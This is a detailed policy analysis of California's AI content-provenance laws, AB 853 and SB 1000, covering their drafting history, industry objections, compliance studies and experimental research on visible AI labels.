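AB 853 began on 19 February 2025 as a one-word edit to SB 942, replacing "any combination" with "a combination". California legislators often introduce such placeholders and add the real content later, as Wicks did on 28 March.

| Draft (2025) | Platforms | Cameras and phones | Tools that remove marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March | Keep all provenance data, and show it or indicate that it exists | Let users turn marking on; open secure hardware to other apps | No rule |
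| 23 May | Show a prescribed label; never remove system data; never keep personal data | Mark by default, with a notice, an indicator and an opt-out | Banned |
| 17 July | As in May | As in May, but from 2028 | Banned |
| 5 September, as enacted | Show standard data in an interface and don't knowingly remove it, from 2027 | Mark by default where feasible, on devices first produced from 2028 | No rule |

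The March draft required platforms to "retain any available provenance data". The Assembly privacy committee's staff pointed out that this could include personal information and suggested limiting the duty to system provenance data. Industry opponents objected that platforms can accidentally damage the data when they compress and convert files, and asked for a ban on intentional removal instead.

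The May draft met some of the requests opponents had made in April. It replaced the duty to keep data with a ban on removing system data and digital signatures. Like AB 1791, it also addressed personal provenance data, barring platforms from keeping it. But the ban on removal still applied when platforms removed data by accident. On 5 September, Wicks's amendments added "knowingly" and "to the extent technically feasible", which gave the opponents nearly everything they had asked for.

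The duty to detect provenance data makes it difficult for a platform to use the word "knowingly" as a loophole by claiming that it never checked what its upload software does. A company that finds a C2PA manifest in a file and then publishes the file without the manifest can hardly say that it didn't know.

The September text also dropped the ban on keeping personal data, so under AB 853 a platform can keep a photograph's location data or delete it.

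The May draft required a conspicuous label, including the AI system's name and version number, on any content with machine-readable provenance data. The September text replaced the label with a "user interface", dropped the version number, limited the notice to reliable data in standard formats and explicitly extended it to camera recordings. The same amendments removed advertising networks and web browsers from the definition of a large online platform. TechNet and CCIA had complained about "rigid compliance obligations" and an "expansive definition", so the changes addressed their complaints at least in part, though the Senate's floor analysis doesn't record who requested the changes.

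**Cameras.** TechNet and CCIA wanted the legislature to phase in the device rules, and the Assembly privacy committee's staff had also suggested a later start. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wicks had agreed by July to a two-year delay, to 2028, because the technology for some kinds of recording was still developing. The September amendments then removed the notice when users first record something, the indicator that marking is on, and an explicit right to opt out. They also removed the duty to open secure hardware to other companies' apps, which could matter a good deal because people who film inside a social media app don't use the phone's own camera app. The enacted rule still covers "content captured by the device", but it no longer mentions other companies' apps.

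**Removal tools.** From May until September, the bill included a ban on any tool or service "designed for the primary purpose of removing latent disclosures". The September amendments deleted it, and the committee and floor analyses don't show who wanted this. One possible reason is that the ban was broader than the one in AB 3211, because it applied even if the removal was unlikely to deceive anyone. It might have covered programs that people use to protect their privacy or that researchers use to test watermarks. Wicks could have restored the narrower wording from AB 3211. Without any ban, AB 853 prohibited platforms from removing marks but didn't prevent anyone from selling software that removes them before the upload.

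### What the opponents still argued

TechNet and CCIA still opposed the bill in September despite the concessions, as did the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy. The supporters were CITED, Consumer Reports, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action, Transparency Coalition.ai and Truepic, a company that sells image authentication. OpenAI and Adobe, which had supported AB 3211, were on neither list.

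The main complaint was about timing. The Consumer Technology Association said that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". TechNet and CCIA added that SB 942 had not yet taken effect, so nobody knew how well it would work. The feasibility clauses and later dates largely answer the first objection. The second objection is stronger than the legislature's response to it, because the final version of AB 853 also postponed SB 942, leaving only five months between the start of the provider duties and the start of the platform duties.

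TechNet and CCIA had also proposed requiring each manufacturer to offer just one product that could mark recordings, so that only customers who wanted the feature would pay for it. This would have been cheaper and would have served professional photographers well enough. But it would have done little for the wider plan, in which most genuine recordings eventually carry a mark, because a witness who films an accident uses whatever phone is at hand.

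The two groups asked for an exemption for devices sold to businesses, whose needs differ from consumers', but didn't get one. A camera that inspects parts on a factory line is a capture device under the Act even if its pictures never leave the building.

Another objection was that the bill covered only large platforms and would miss fringe sites, which are the least likely to adopt provenance standards voluntarily. That is true, but it supports a broader bill. A fake that starts on a small site can still do most of its damage on a large one, where the duties apply.

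The opponents had a stronger argument when they asked who is responsible for content hosted elsewhere. AB 853 refers to content "distributed on" a platform. A search engine shows small copies of pictures from millions of other websites, and a social network displays a preview image when a user posts a link. TechNet and CCIA asked in April and again in September whether the platform must read and preserve the original's provenance data in these cases, but the final text doesn't specify this.

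They also warned about privacy. The final bill protects users better than the March draft did, but one risk remains. The bill defines a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" behind the signed information, and it excludes a signature's contents from its definition of personal provenance data. Platforms can't knowingly remove the signature, which helps a photographer who wants credit but could get someone in trouble if they film the police and forget that an app signs each video in their name.

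### The votes and the seven-month delay

AB 853 passed easily at every stage. The Assembly approved it 58 to 2 on 2 June, with Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson voting against. The Senate approved the rewritten version 30 to 6 on 11 September, six days after the final amendments, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 60 to 4 the next day. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

AB 853 was meant to strengthen SB 942, but its September amendments also delayed the whole Act by seven months, from 1 January to 2 August 2026, to match the European Union's AI Act. AI companies learned of the change less than twelve weeks before their duties would have begun, and the legislature gained most of another session to rewrite those duties before they took effect.

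## SB 1000 (2026): every provider should use hidden labels in a shared format

Senator Josh Becker used the extra months to revise his 2024 law, SB 942, and introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026. The bill still required the company behind a generator to mark the generator's output, but it changed the requirements for the mark. Becker argued that provenance technology had developed so much that SB 942 no longer described the leading methods accurately. He also said that a provider could lawfully use a mark that no platform had a duty to read. In a statement that CalMatters reproduces, he warned of a "fragmented ecosystem" in which platforms never pass new kinds of marks on to their users.

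His solution was for every provider to embed a hidden mark that other companies' software can read. The bill removed the 1,000,000-user threshold and the option of a visible label.

### How far the technology had moved

OpenAI's products are a useful test of Becker's first claim. In 2024 the company was previewing a classifier, a program that estimates from a picture whether AI made it. By May 2026 its images had both a signed C2PA manifest and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and a public tool looked for both, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Eddan Katz of Encypher, a start-up that helps people verify digital content, described a similar shift at Becker's news conference on 3 August. Piedmont Exedra reported that companies like Encypher now check for a record of how the content was made instead of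 looking for signs of AI in it.

The name "AI detection tool" no longer fitted, but the duty behind it was less outdated than Becker suggested. SB 942 already required the tool to show any system provenance data it found, and OpenAI was attaching C2PA manifests to DALL-E images when the legislature passed the bill. SB 1000 also kept the requirement that the hidden mark be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". This is the condition that suits C2PA least, as OpenAI itself warns that metadata can be lost or stripped.

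### How wide the gap was

Becker's second claim, that SB 942 didn't require embedded information to be consistent or interoperable with "widely adopted standards", is wrong if read literally. SB 942 required a hidden mark to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". The problem was the narrower test in AB 853, which only required platforms to look for formats that a standards body had adopted.

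If the legislature had left both texts alone, the result in 2027 would have depended on the mark that a provider chose:

| Provider's mark | Did the provider comply? | Did platforms have to look for it? |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest only | Doubtful, because anyone can remove it | Yes |
| Private watermark only | Arguably | No |
| Both | Yes, most likely | Only for the manifest |

The gap was small for large C2PA members such as OpenAI, whose manifests platforms could have read anyway. It was wider for smaller companies, many of which SB 1000 newly brought under the Act. A start-up choosing its first hidden label would have had no clear legal reason to pick one that platforms read. SB 942 even encouraged it to choose a watermark instead, since watermarks meet the law's permanence condition better than metadata does. Becker exaggerated the defect, but it was worth fixing before the platforms'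 duties began.

### What the new wording does

Under SB 942, any data in a file counted as provenance data if it was there to verify the file's authenticity, origin or history. SB 1000 defines provenance data as information about where content came from and how it changed, and adds the condition that its format must comply or work with the widely adopted specifications of an established standards body. AB 853 had applied nearly the same test, but only to platforms. Senate staff explained that the new definition was meant to align the whole Act and ensure that platforms decipher the information.

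The bill also changed the rule on hidden marks, which must now be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". "Interoperable" is stronger than "consistent", because a company could say its secret watermark was consistent with industry practice but can hardly call it interoperable if nobody else's software can read it.

Together, the two changes close most of the gap. A small one remains because the rule on hidden marks still refers to "industry standards" without mentioning a standards body. If several large companies used the same proprietary watermark, a provider could argue that it was a recognised industry standard, while a platform could reply that no standards body had adopted it. This is plausible because Google and OpenAI already share SynthID. The drafters could have avoided the problem by using the same phrase in both places.

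The new definition also narrows what the checking tool must display. The tool must show any system provenance data it detects, but data in a private format no longer counts as provenance data. A viewer who uploads the picture of the flooded Sacramento street could learn that a company's generator made it but not see the version or the date, if those details are only in a private watermark.

SB 1000 requires a shared format but doesn't ban extra marks. A company can embed a new watermark immediately and attach a C2PA manifest as well, as OpenAI does with SynthID. One objection to a shared format is that standards bodies work slowly and a company with a better watermark shouldn't have to wait for them, and the bill's own findings call for legislation to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic". The requirement does mean adding a second mark, but it needn't delay the better one.

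### The verification tool

The disclosure verification tool keeps the basic functions of the old detection tool, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

SB 1000's most practical change lets a provider send users to somebody else's detection tool. That tool must meet all the Act's requirements and be compatible with the provider's hidden marks, and the provider must link to it clearly and conspicuously in its own generator. SB 942 didn't address whether providers could do this.

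This should help small companies, which may not have the staff to build and maintain a checker. It also partly answers Alan Kyle's complaint in 2024 that a viewer might have to try fifty websites. If forty of the fifty companies shared one checker, the viewer would have eleven places to try. The option also gives companies a reason to use a shared format, because any competent checker can read a C2PA manifest, while a company with a private watermark would have to give the outside checker access to its decoder.

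SB 1000 gives providers more freedom to restrict access to their detection tools. SB 942 allowed reasonable limits only to protect the GenAI system itself. Probing the tool to learn how to erase a watermark is an attack on the watermark, but not obviously on the GenAI system. SB 1000 also permits limits that prevent "misuse of the tool for malicious purposes", which plainly covers that attack. A provider could treat researchers who test its watermark as attackers, but its limits still have to be reasonable.

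### Names, consent and data collection

SB 942 barred the tool from showing any personal provenance data. That protected people who wanted to stay anonymous, but an illustrator who wanted credit couldn't have the tool display her name. SB 1000 lets the tool show personal information if she expressly consents. The provider must first tell her what the tool may reveal and that she can't retract the information from copies already in circulation.

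The bill also removed an exception for digital signatures. Under the old definition, information in a signature did not count as personal provenance data, so the tool could display a person's name from it. Now the tool can display the name only with that person's consent. The protection is limited because the rule applies only to the tools that providers offer under the Act, and anyone can open the same file with other C2PA software.

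SB 1000 made the limits on data collection stricter in most respects. A provider can't collect, use, keep, sell or share personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". It can keep contact details only to communicate with users who have agreed to hear from it. However, SB 1000 dropped the old duty to delete submitted files once the provider no longer needed them. A provider can therefore keep a submitted picture of an empty beach, though probably not one of an identifiable person.

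TechNet, which had opposed SB 942 for most of 2024, supported SB 1000 on condition that Becker amend it further. In June, TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill restricted the "limited operational data" companies need to maintain and improve their tools, and relied too heavily on user feedback. The Act requires providers to collect feedback, but users who get a wrong answer may never find out.

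The objection is only partly convincing. Engineers can still record error rates, file types and other non-personal data, and they can test the tool on pictures from their own generator. TechNet has a stronger case on abuse. To catch someone attacking a watermark, a company may need to track which account or internet address sends each file, and both can count as personal information under California privacy law. The Act allows but doesn't require companies to block such a user, so the tracking may not be "strictly necessary" for compliance. Becker did not change this part of the bill after TechNet's letter. A short exception for security data would have solved the problem without letting companies build profiles of the tool's users.

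Another privacy rule may go further than anyone intended. A provider can't require personal information for access to its verification tool or GenAI system, except what compliance with the Act strictly requires. Read literally, this would stop a company from requiring an email address for an image generator account, because the Act doesn't require one. The March draft already had this rule, but its only exception was for information needed to let the tool show a consenting user's details. The June amendments replaced that exception with the one for compliance. The committee analyses don't mention a plan to ban compulsory accounts, so a court might well read the rule more narrowly.

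### Which files need a mark

SB 1000 settled whether edited photographs need hidden marks by requiring them in content that the system "created or altered". For example, a real photograph of a dry street now needs a hidden mark if a generator adds a flood to it.

The mark must also show whether the system created the content or altered it, a distinction added in June. The February and March drafts would have required it to show whether the content was "generated or modified by artificial intelligence", which would have been little use to viewers because it is true of every file from an AI generator. A viewer of the altered street can now learn that the picture had an earlier version, but not that the water is fake.

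The mark isn't necessary if the system made only a *minor modification*. The Act lists these:

- changes to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversions
- denoising, and removing background noise from audio

The list addresses a real problem. Many photo-editing programs now use AI for routine corrections. If a journalist used one to brighten a genuine photograph of a flood, an AI mark could lead readers to doubt the picture.

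The list is weak because it goes by the type of edit and ignores the effect. Cropping can remove the person who threw the first punch in a fight. "Scaling" could include AI enlargement, which invents detail such as the features of a blurred face. CITED, which had sponsored AB 853, supported the general idea but asked for more specific descriptions. The June amendments removed "resampling" and changed "resizing" to "file resizing", but CITED's criticism still applies to scaling. Also requiring that the edit not materially change what the content shows would have dealt with both examples.

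SB 1000 also moved the words "technically feasible". In SB 942 they qualified only the four items of information and the mark's resistance to removal. They now qualify the whole duty, so a provider can argue that it had no feasible way to mark a certain kind of file or to make the mark follow an industry standard. Audio formats without a workable standard are a likely example.

The new text is stricter in another respect. SB 942 required the items of information only where including them was "technically feasible and reasonable", and SB 1000 deleted "and reasonable". A company can no longer argue that including its system's version would be possible but too expensive.

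The mark must now be hard to "tamper with" as well as hard to remove, which addresses part of the forgery problem that SB 942 ignored. The new requirement covers changing the date in an existing mark. It less clearly covers adding a false AI mark to a genuine photograph, since there was no earlier mark to tamper with.

### The four versions and the votes

| Version (2026) | Format of the hidden mark | What needs a mark | Tool and privacy | Other changes |
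|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Industry standard, or readable by the provider's own tool | Content the system created | Personal information shown only with consent | Removes the threshold and the visible-label option; redefines provenance data |
| 26 March | Industry standard, and readable by the provider's own tool | As in February | Adds the limit on demanding personal information for access | Drops an exemption for accessibility products |
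| 9 June | As in March, with slightly different wording | Content created or altered, except by minor modification, where feasible | Allows third-party tools; tightens the limits on data | Adds a disclosure about assistive technology |
| 21 August, as enacted | As in June | As in June | As in June | Ends some lawsuits; changes the rules on licensees and exemptions |

The February draft would have widened the gap between providers and platforms. It deleted the unconditional requirement to follow industry standards and let a provider use a non-standard mark as long as its own tool could find it, though no platform would have had to read such a mark. Becker's criticism that SB 942 lacks a common standard also applies to this first draft of his. The March amendments restored the requirement and added the word "interoperable".

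Few legislators opposed the bill. The Senate privacy committee approved it 8 to 1 on 13 April, and the full Senate passed it 33 to 1 on 19 May, with only Senator Choi against. Two Assembly committees then approved it with no votes against. The most opposition came in a procedural vote on 21 August, when the Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its rules. It amended the bill on the floor the same day and passed it 72 to 0 on 25 August. The Senate accepted the changes 40 to 0 on 27 August.

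No organisation registered opposition. TechNet called the updates "vital" and praised the emphasis on hidden marks, but asked for an exemption for business customers and changes to the rules on data and licensees. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supported an earlier version, saying it moved the law from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". That overstates the change, since SB 942 already required embedded disclosures.

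### Why the bill missed its deadline

SB 1000 was supposed to replace the earlier rules before they took effect on 2 August. Senator Josh Becker's office incorrectly announced the date as 1 August.

The bill was ready for a vote of the full Assembly on 2 July, but its official history lists no further action until 21 August. The legislature takes a summer recess, and even if the Assembly had passed the bill at once, the Senate would have had to vote again because the Assembly had amended it in June. Negotiations were also unfinished. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, had complained that the bill didn't distinguish synthetic voices for people who can't speak from other AI audio. Committee staff suggested more time for such systems, and the August amendments provided it.

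The bill reached Governor Newsom on 2 September, and he signed it on 30 September, the last day he could, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The old rules therefore applied for 59 days, 31 before the bill reached him and 28 while it awaited his signature.

The legislature could have avoided this by passing a short bill to postpone the start again, as it had done in 2025, but no version of SB 1000 changed the date. Another delay would have left California with no duties for those weeks, including those nearly everyone wanted to keep.

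TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reported that lawmakers were already considering changes to several of the requirements that had just taken effect. A company without a visible-label option could build one to meet a requirement that would probably soon disappear, or ignore the requirement and risk the penalty. At $5,000 a day, the penalty for 59 days would be $295,000, which may be less than a large AI company would spend on designing, testing and translating the feature.

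### The clause that ends lawsuits

The August amendments almost removed that risk. A lawsuit filed under the Act before SB 1000 took effect can't continue if the conduct would be legal under the new text. Suppose a city attorney had sued a video generator's owner on 1 September for offering neither a visible label nor a detection tool. From 30 September, only the claim about the tool would have continued, because the Act still requires a detection tool but no longer requires a visible label.

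Penalising companies for ignoring a rule that the legislature had already voted to repeal would have been harsh. But the clause rewards companies that risked waiting for the repeal, while those that obeyed the law in August get nothing for the money they spent. The legislature had a reasonable excuse for this, since it had caused the problem by finishing late.

The clause applies only to lawsuits filed before 30 September, so it doesn't cover one filed in October over a label missing in August. A judge might still dismiss that case because the duty no longer exists, but the drafters could have settled the matter by using the date of the conduct instead of the filing date.

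### What companies did

The best evidence on compliance comes from Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS. They examined thirteen companies whose estimated traffic met the old threshold: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator.

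The results were public by 18 August, when Gonzalez summarised them for the trade publication Compliance Week. The new duties had therefore applied for at most sixteen days when the results came out, though the companies had known about them for almost two years. Some of the seven may have been relying on a general C2PA checker, which SB 1000 now allows if the provider links to it clearly in its own product.

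The missed images may be the more serious finding. Building a website takes time, but a company that controls both the mark and the detection tool should be able to recognise its own images. If the files still had their marks when the testers uploaded them, the tool failed to detect those marks, and SB 942 did not excuse that failure. If the generator never added a mark, the company broke the Act's main rule.

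On 31 July, two days before the Act's duties began, OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to supported audio, extended its public checking tool from images to audio, and gave outside developers API access. The Act may not have been the main reason, since the announcement didn't mention it and similar European rules took effect on the same day as the Act's duties. The Act also covers video, but OpenAI didn't announce video checks for the tool. When the tool finds no mark, it gives no firm answer, which is sensible because someone may have removed the mark.

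Meta and Google did not answer when Piedmont Exedra asked on 3 August whether they were complying.

### Whether anyone enforced it

No lawsuit under the Act had drawn public attention by early December 2026, although a city or county could have filed one without publicity. Indicator's findings gave public lawyers an obvious starting point for a case. Until 30 September, they also had good reason to wait, because SB 1000 could have ended part of any case they brought. A company without any verification tool violated the old version of the law and still violates the new one.

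California Attorney General Rob Bonta did take action against an AI company, but over a different issue. On the day Newsom signed SB 1000, Bonta's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI about incidents involving the company's models and said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

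Viewers who find that a company has no checker can complain to these officials but can't sue under the Act themselves (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

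## Should people see a label on AI content?

California lawmakers reversed their position on visible labels within two and a half years. The March 2024 draft of SB 942 required labels, the version that became law made them optional for users, and SB 1000 removed them from the Act. Senator Becker and SB 1000's supporters thought hidden marks were more reliable, but CITED objected that ordinary people can't see them.

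### The case against visible labels

The official reason for the repeal was that visible labels are "easy to spoof" and could confuse people, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026). Anyone can type "AI-generated" across a genuine photograph in a few seconds. Young and colleagues write that novices can also remove real labels, and cite reports that tools for erasing the visible watermark from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 flooded the web in October 2025. They still think visible marks are useful where nobody wants to deceive, because these help make disclosure normal. But they worry that people who take a visible label at face value won't check the more reliable hidden data.

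The repeal does little to prevent forgery, because someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a flooded Sacramento street can still paste a false label on it. At most, the repeal makes the false label less convincing. If every large generator offered a similar label, people would get used to seeing it and might be more likely to trust a forged one.

Becker argued that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic" and that labeled content is suspect. This is a better argument against SB 942's optional label than against a compulsory one. People who want to deceive others would decline an optional label, so its absence would not show that a picture was real. But viewers who had seen the label on honest users' AI pictures might still assume that pictures without it were real.

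A single label also works poorly for edited pictures. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that "AI-generated" tags reduce a complex process to a misleading binary, since people and AI often make things together. Under SB 942, a photographer who used a generator to remove a lamp post from a photo of a real street would have been offered the same label as someone who generated an image of the whole street. Meta had a similar problem and changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it wrongly flagged their pictures. The legislature could have fixed this with a separate label for edited content. SB 1000 instead makes that distinction in the hidden mark, which most viewers won't see.

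The legislature gave another reason in SB 1000's findings, which CalMatters reproduces: conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. The findings give no example, but a conflict would arise if somebody pasted "AI-generated" on a photograph that still had a signed camera record. A viewer would see the AI label, while a checking tool would report that the photograph came from a camera. A generator's own label would rarely cause such a conflict, since the same software would add both marks together. Most conflicts would come from tampering, which the repeal doesn't prevent.

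The most serious harm anyone raised involves child sexual abuse material. ForensicVB, a company that supported SB 1000, told the Senate committee that offenders on the dark web reportedly label recordings of real abuse as "AI-generated" so that investigators will turn to other files first, which could delay the rescue of a child. This is a weak argument for the repeal, because offenders add the false labels themselves and don't need a generator that offers one. Investigators shouldn't rank cases by a caption that any offender can write, whatever the Act requires. They can't fully trust hidden AI marks either, since people can forge those too. ForensicVB's argument would be stronger against compulsory labels if these became so familiar that investigators started to rely on them.

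AI tools can add visible labels to their output. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested ten popular tools in September 2026 and found visible watermarks on the output of five: CapCut, Gemini, HappyHorse, Kling AI and Luma. TechNet nevertheless called visible labelling requirements "unfeasible" in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes. Its objection is stronger for permanent labels, since nobody knows how to make a caption that an image editor can't erase. But SB 942 required permanence only as far as it was technically feasible, so a provider that offered a removable label would probably have complied.

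### How much the repeal took away

CITED replied that visible labels "remain the most accessible way" for consumers to learn quickly where content came from. It accepted that labels could mislead people but thought their usefulness outweighed this risk "in the vast majority of use cases". It added that Washington State's legislature had just passed a similar bill that kept visible labels. CITED's point about speed is hard to dispute, since a label reaches people who would never think to use a checking tool.

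However, the repealed rule only gave the person making the picture the option to label it. A scammer would have declined, and an honest user can still write a caption saying the picture is AI-generated. Companies can keep offering labels voluntarily. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let people label their own uploads as AI content, and all but X require it for some realistic material.

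Some people use these options. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that post AI content with the help of AI agents. The accounts' owners had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%. TikTok requires disclosure, so an optional label would probably appear on fewer posts. Creators may also have a reason to avoid labels, since some studies find that people engage less with labelled content.

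The repeal did take away a label that stays with the picture when people share it. If someone downloads a labelled video from Instagram and sends it to a family chat, Instagram's label is lost, but a label written into the video itself remains. That advantage applies only to content whose makers chose the label, so the practical loss is small, and much smaller than the loss in June 2024, when legislators made the label optional.

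### Viewers treat the label as a verdict

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing SB 942's label. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union viewed 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half of the pictures were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of the claims paired with each kind of picture were true.

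The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture. For the last group, the label was missing from a third of the AI pictures and wrongly appeared on a third of the human-made ones. Participants then judged whether each claim was true.

The label helped a little with the posts that worry lawmakers most, which are false claims illustrated with AI pictures. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups shown labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Their judgment of true claims with human-made pictures didn't change.

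To find the overall effect, the researchers used a standard measure of how well a person can tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims that the person believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at the task. A person who believes half of the true claims would score 0.47 if they also believed 32% of the false ones, and 0.41 if they believed 34%. The difference in average scores was barely statistically significant.

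This supports both halves of Becker's argument, because people treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The researchers told participants in the label groups that the platform had a system for labelling AI images, which could have made a missing label more reassuring. They also had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI pictures, and the equal mix of true and false posts doesn't resemble a normal feed. The participants came from an online panel that doesn't represent the public.

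Other research on unlabelled content is mixed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which posts without a credibility warning gained credibility when other posts had one. Explaining the warning policy to participants didn't remove the effect. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on news headlines found no such effect.

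Even so, about 76% of the participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms. Participants didn't entirely trust the labels, however. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without a label, although there were none. The question may have suggested this to them.

### The wording of the label

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings in two surveys of 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image, either without a label or with a label in a small banner below the image. They later said how much they believed the post's claim.

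In the October survey, an "AI-Generated" banner reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is a small effect. A "Manipulated" banner reduced it by 0.27. In the December survey, a banner saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain "AI-Generated" banner had no clear effect in either survey on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

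SB 942's label had to identify content as AI-generated, which is weaker than a warning that the content may mislead. The company behind a generator could hardly give that warning, because it doesn't know whether a picture of a flood will illustrate a novel or a false news report. A platform is better placed to give it because it can see the caption.

These surveys also support CITED. Participants rated the "AI-Generated" banner more helpful for understanding how the image was made than a "False" banner (by 0.38 standard deviations) or a "Misleading" one (by 0.65). But every image was misleading, so the researchers couldn't measure whether labels also reduce belief in true posts. Each person saw only one post, so they couldn't test effects on unlabelled posts nearby. Some participants said they had missed the banner at first, and many Americans knew little about generative AI in 2023.

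### Warned viewers still believe some of what they see

A label can tell people that a video is fake without cancelling the video's effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the 275-person experiment, participants watched a fictional local official appear to admit taking a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes").

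| What participants watched | Warning beforehand | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|---|
| Video with noise covering the confession | None | −0.29 |
| Deepfake confession | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake confession | This video is a deepfake | 0.62 |
| Real recording of an actor confessing | None | 2.18 |
| Real recording of an actor confessing | This video is a deepfake (a false warning) | 1.29 |

The warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. Across the experiments, the video still influenced people who believed the warning. The last row suggests that a guilty official could benefit from a forged label on a real recording. These numbers are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The official was also fictional, so some participants may have treated his confession as part of the story.

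*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,250 people in Britain. The study's deepfake showed a woman on a podcast accusing an invented politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made viewers less sure of his guilt, but they were still more sure of it than people who had never seen the video.

Advertisers and campaigners also use AI openly to persuade people, and here labels seem to matter even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that AI had written a message made no significant difference to how much it persuaded them, although 92% of those who were told who the author was believed it. The label also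 didn't affect how accurate they thought the message was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels did lower perceived accuracy in a nationally representative British sample, but again had no significant effect on support for the policies. Both experiments used text, which the Act's marking duties don't cover. *From AI labels to trust* tested video and found that a label made AI videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change people's trust in them or willingness to share them.

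### Which side the experiments support

None of these experiments tested SB 942's label exactly. That label would have been part of the file, and users would have chosen whether to add it.

| Experiment | Label or warning | Position | Main difference from SB 942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | "AI-Generated" | Corner of the picture | Participants thought the platform had added it |
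| Wittenberg and colleagues | "AI-Generated" and other wordings | Banner below the picture | Not part of the picture |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | The video is a deepfake | Before the video | Stronger wording, and harder to miss |
| Spearing and colleagues | The video is a deepfake and "likely to be false" | Before the video | Also a judgment about whether the content is true |

A small optional caption would probably have less effect than the warnings in the two deepfake studies. The closest test of an optional scheme was in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, where a third of the AI pictures shown to one group had no label. That group rejected fewer of the false claims that came with AI pictures than the group with correct labels did. Under an optional scheme, far more than a third of AI pictures might have no label.

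CITED's claim is the better supported of the two because it is narrower. People who see an "AI-generated" label generally learn how the content was made. Becker is right that some also draw conclusions about whether it is true, but the measured harm and the measured protection against false claims are both small. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether knowing the content's origin is valuable in itself. In 2024 Becker called that knowledge a consumer's right, and by that standard the experiments favour a visible label.

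### Whether a platform notice can do the same job

The notice that large online platforms must show from January 2027 has several advantages over SB 942's label. It doesn't depend on whether the person who made the picture wanted a label. It is also harder to forge, because the platform controls the space around a post. AB 853 requires notices for camera recordings too, so they won't simply go unlabeled. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend this kind of positive evidence, and YouTube already marks some videos as "Captured with a camera".

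The notice has a similar problem to the one Becker saw in visible labels. An AI picture that has lost its hidden mark will appear without a notice next to pictures that have one, and people may assume it is real. If that risk was a good reason to drop SB 942's label, it is also a reason to worry about the notice. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI content to four large platforms in September 2026, the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads.

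Another weakness is that people may not see the notice. Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. AB 853 requires a conspicuous notice, but a company could argue that a prominent link is enough. Also, when somebody downloads a picture, the copy includes any label in the picture itself but not the platform's notice.

On a large social network, a visible notice should inform people better than an optional label, provided that the hidden marks survive and the platform reads them. The notice can't replace a label on copies shared elsewhere.

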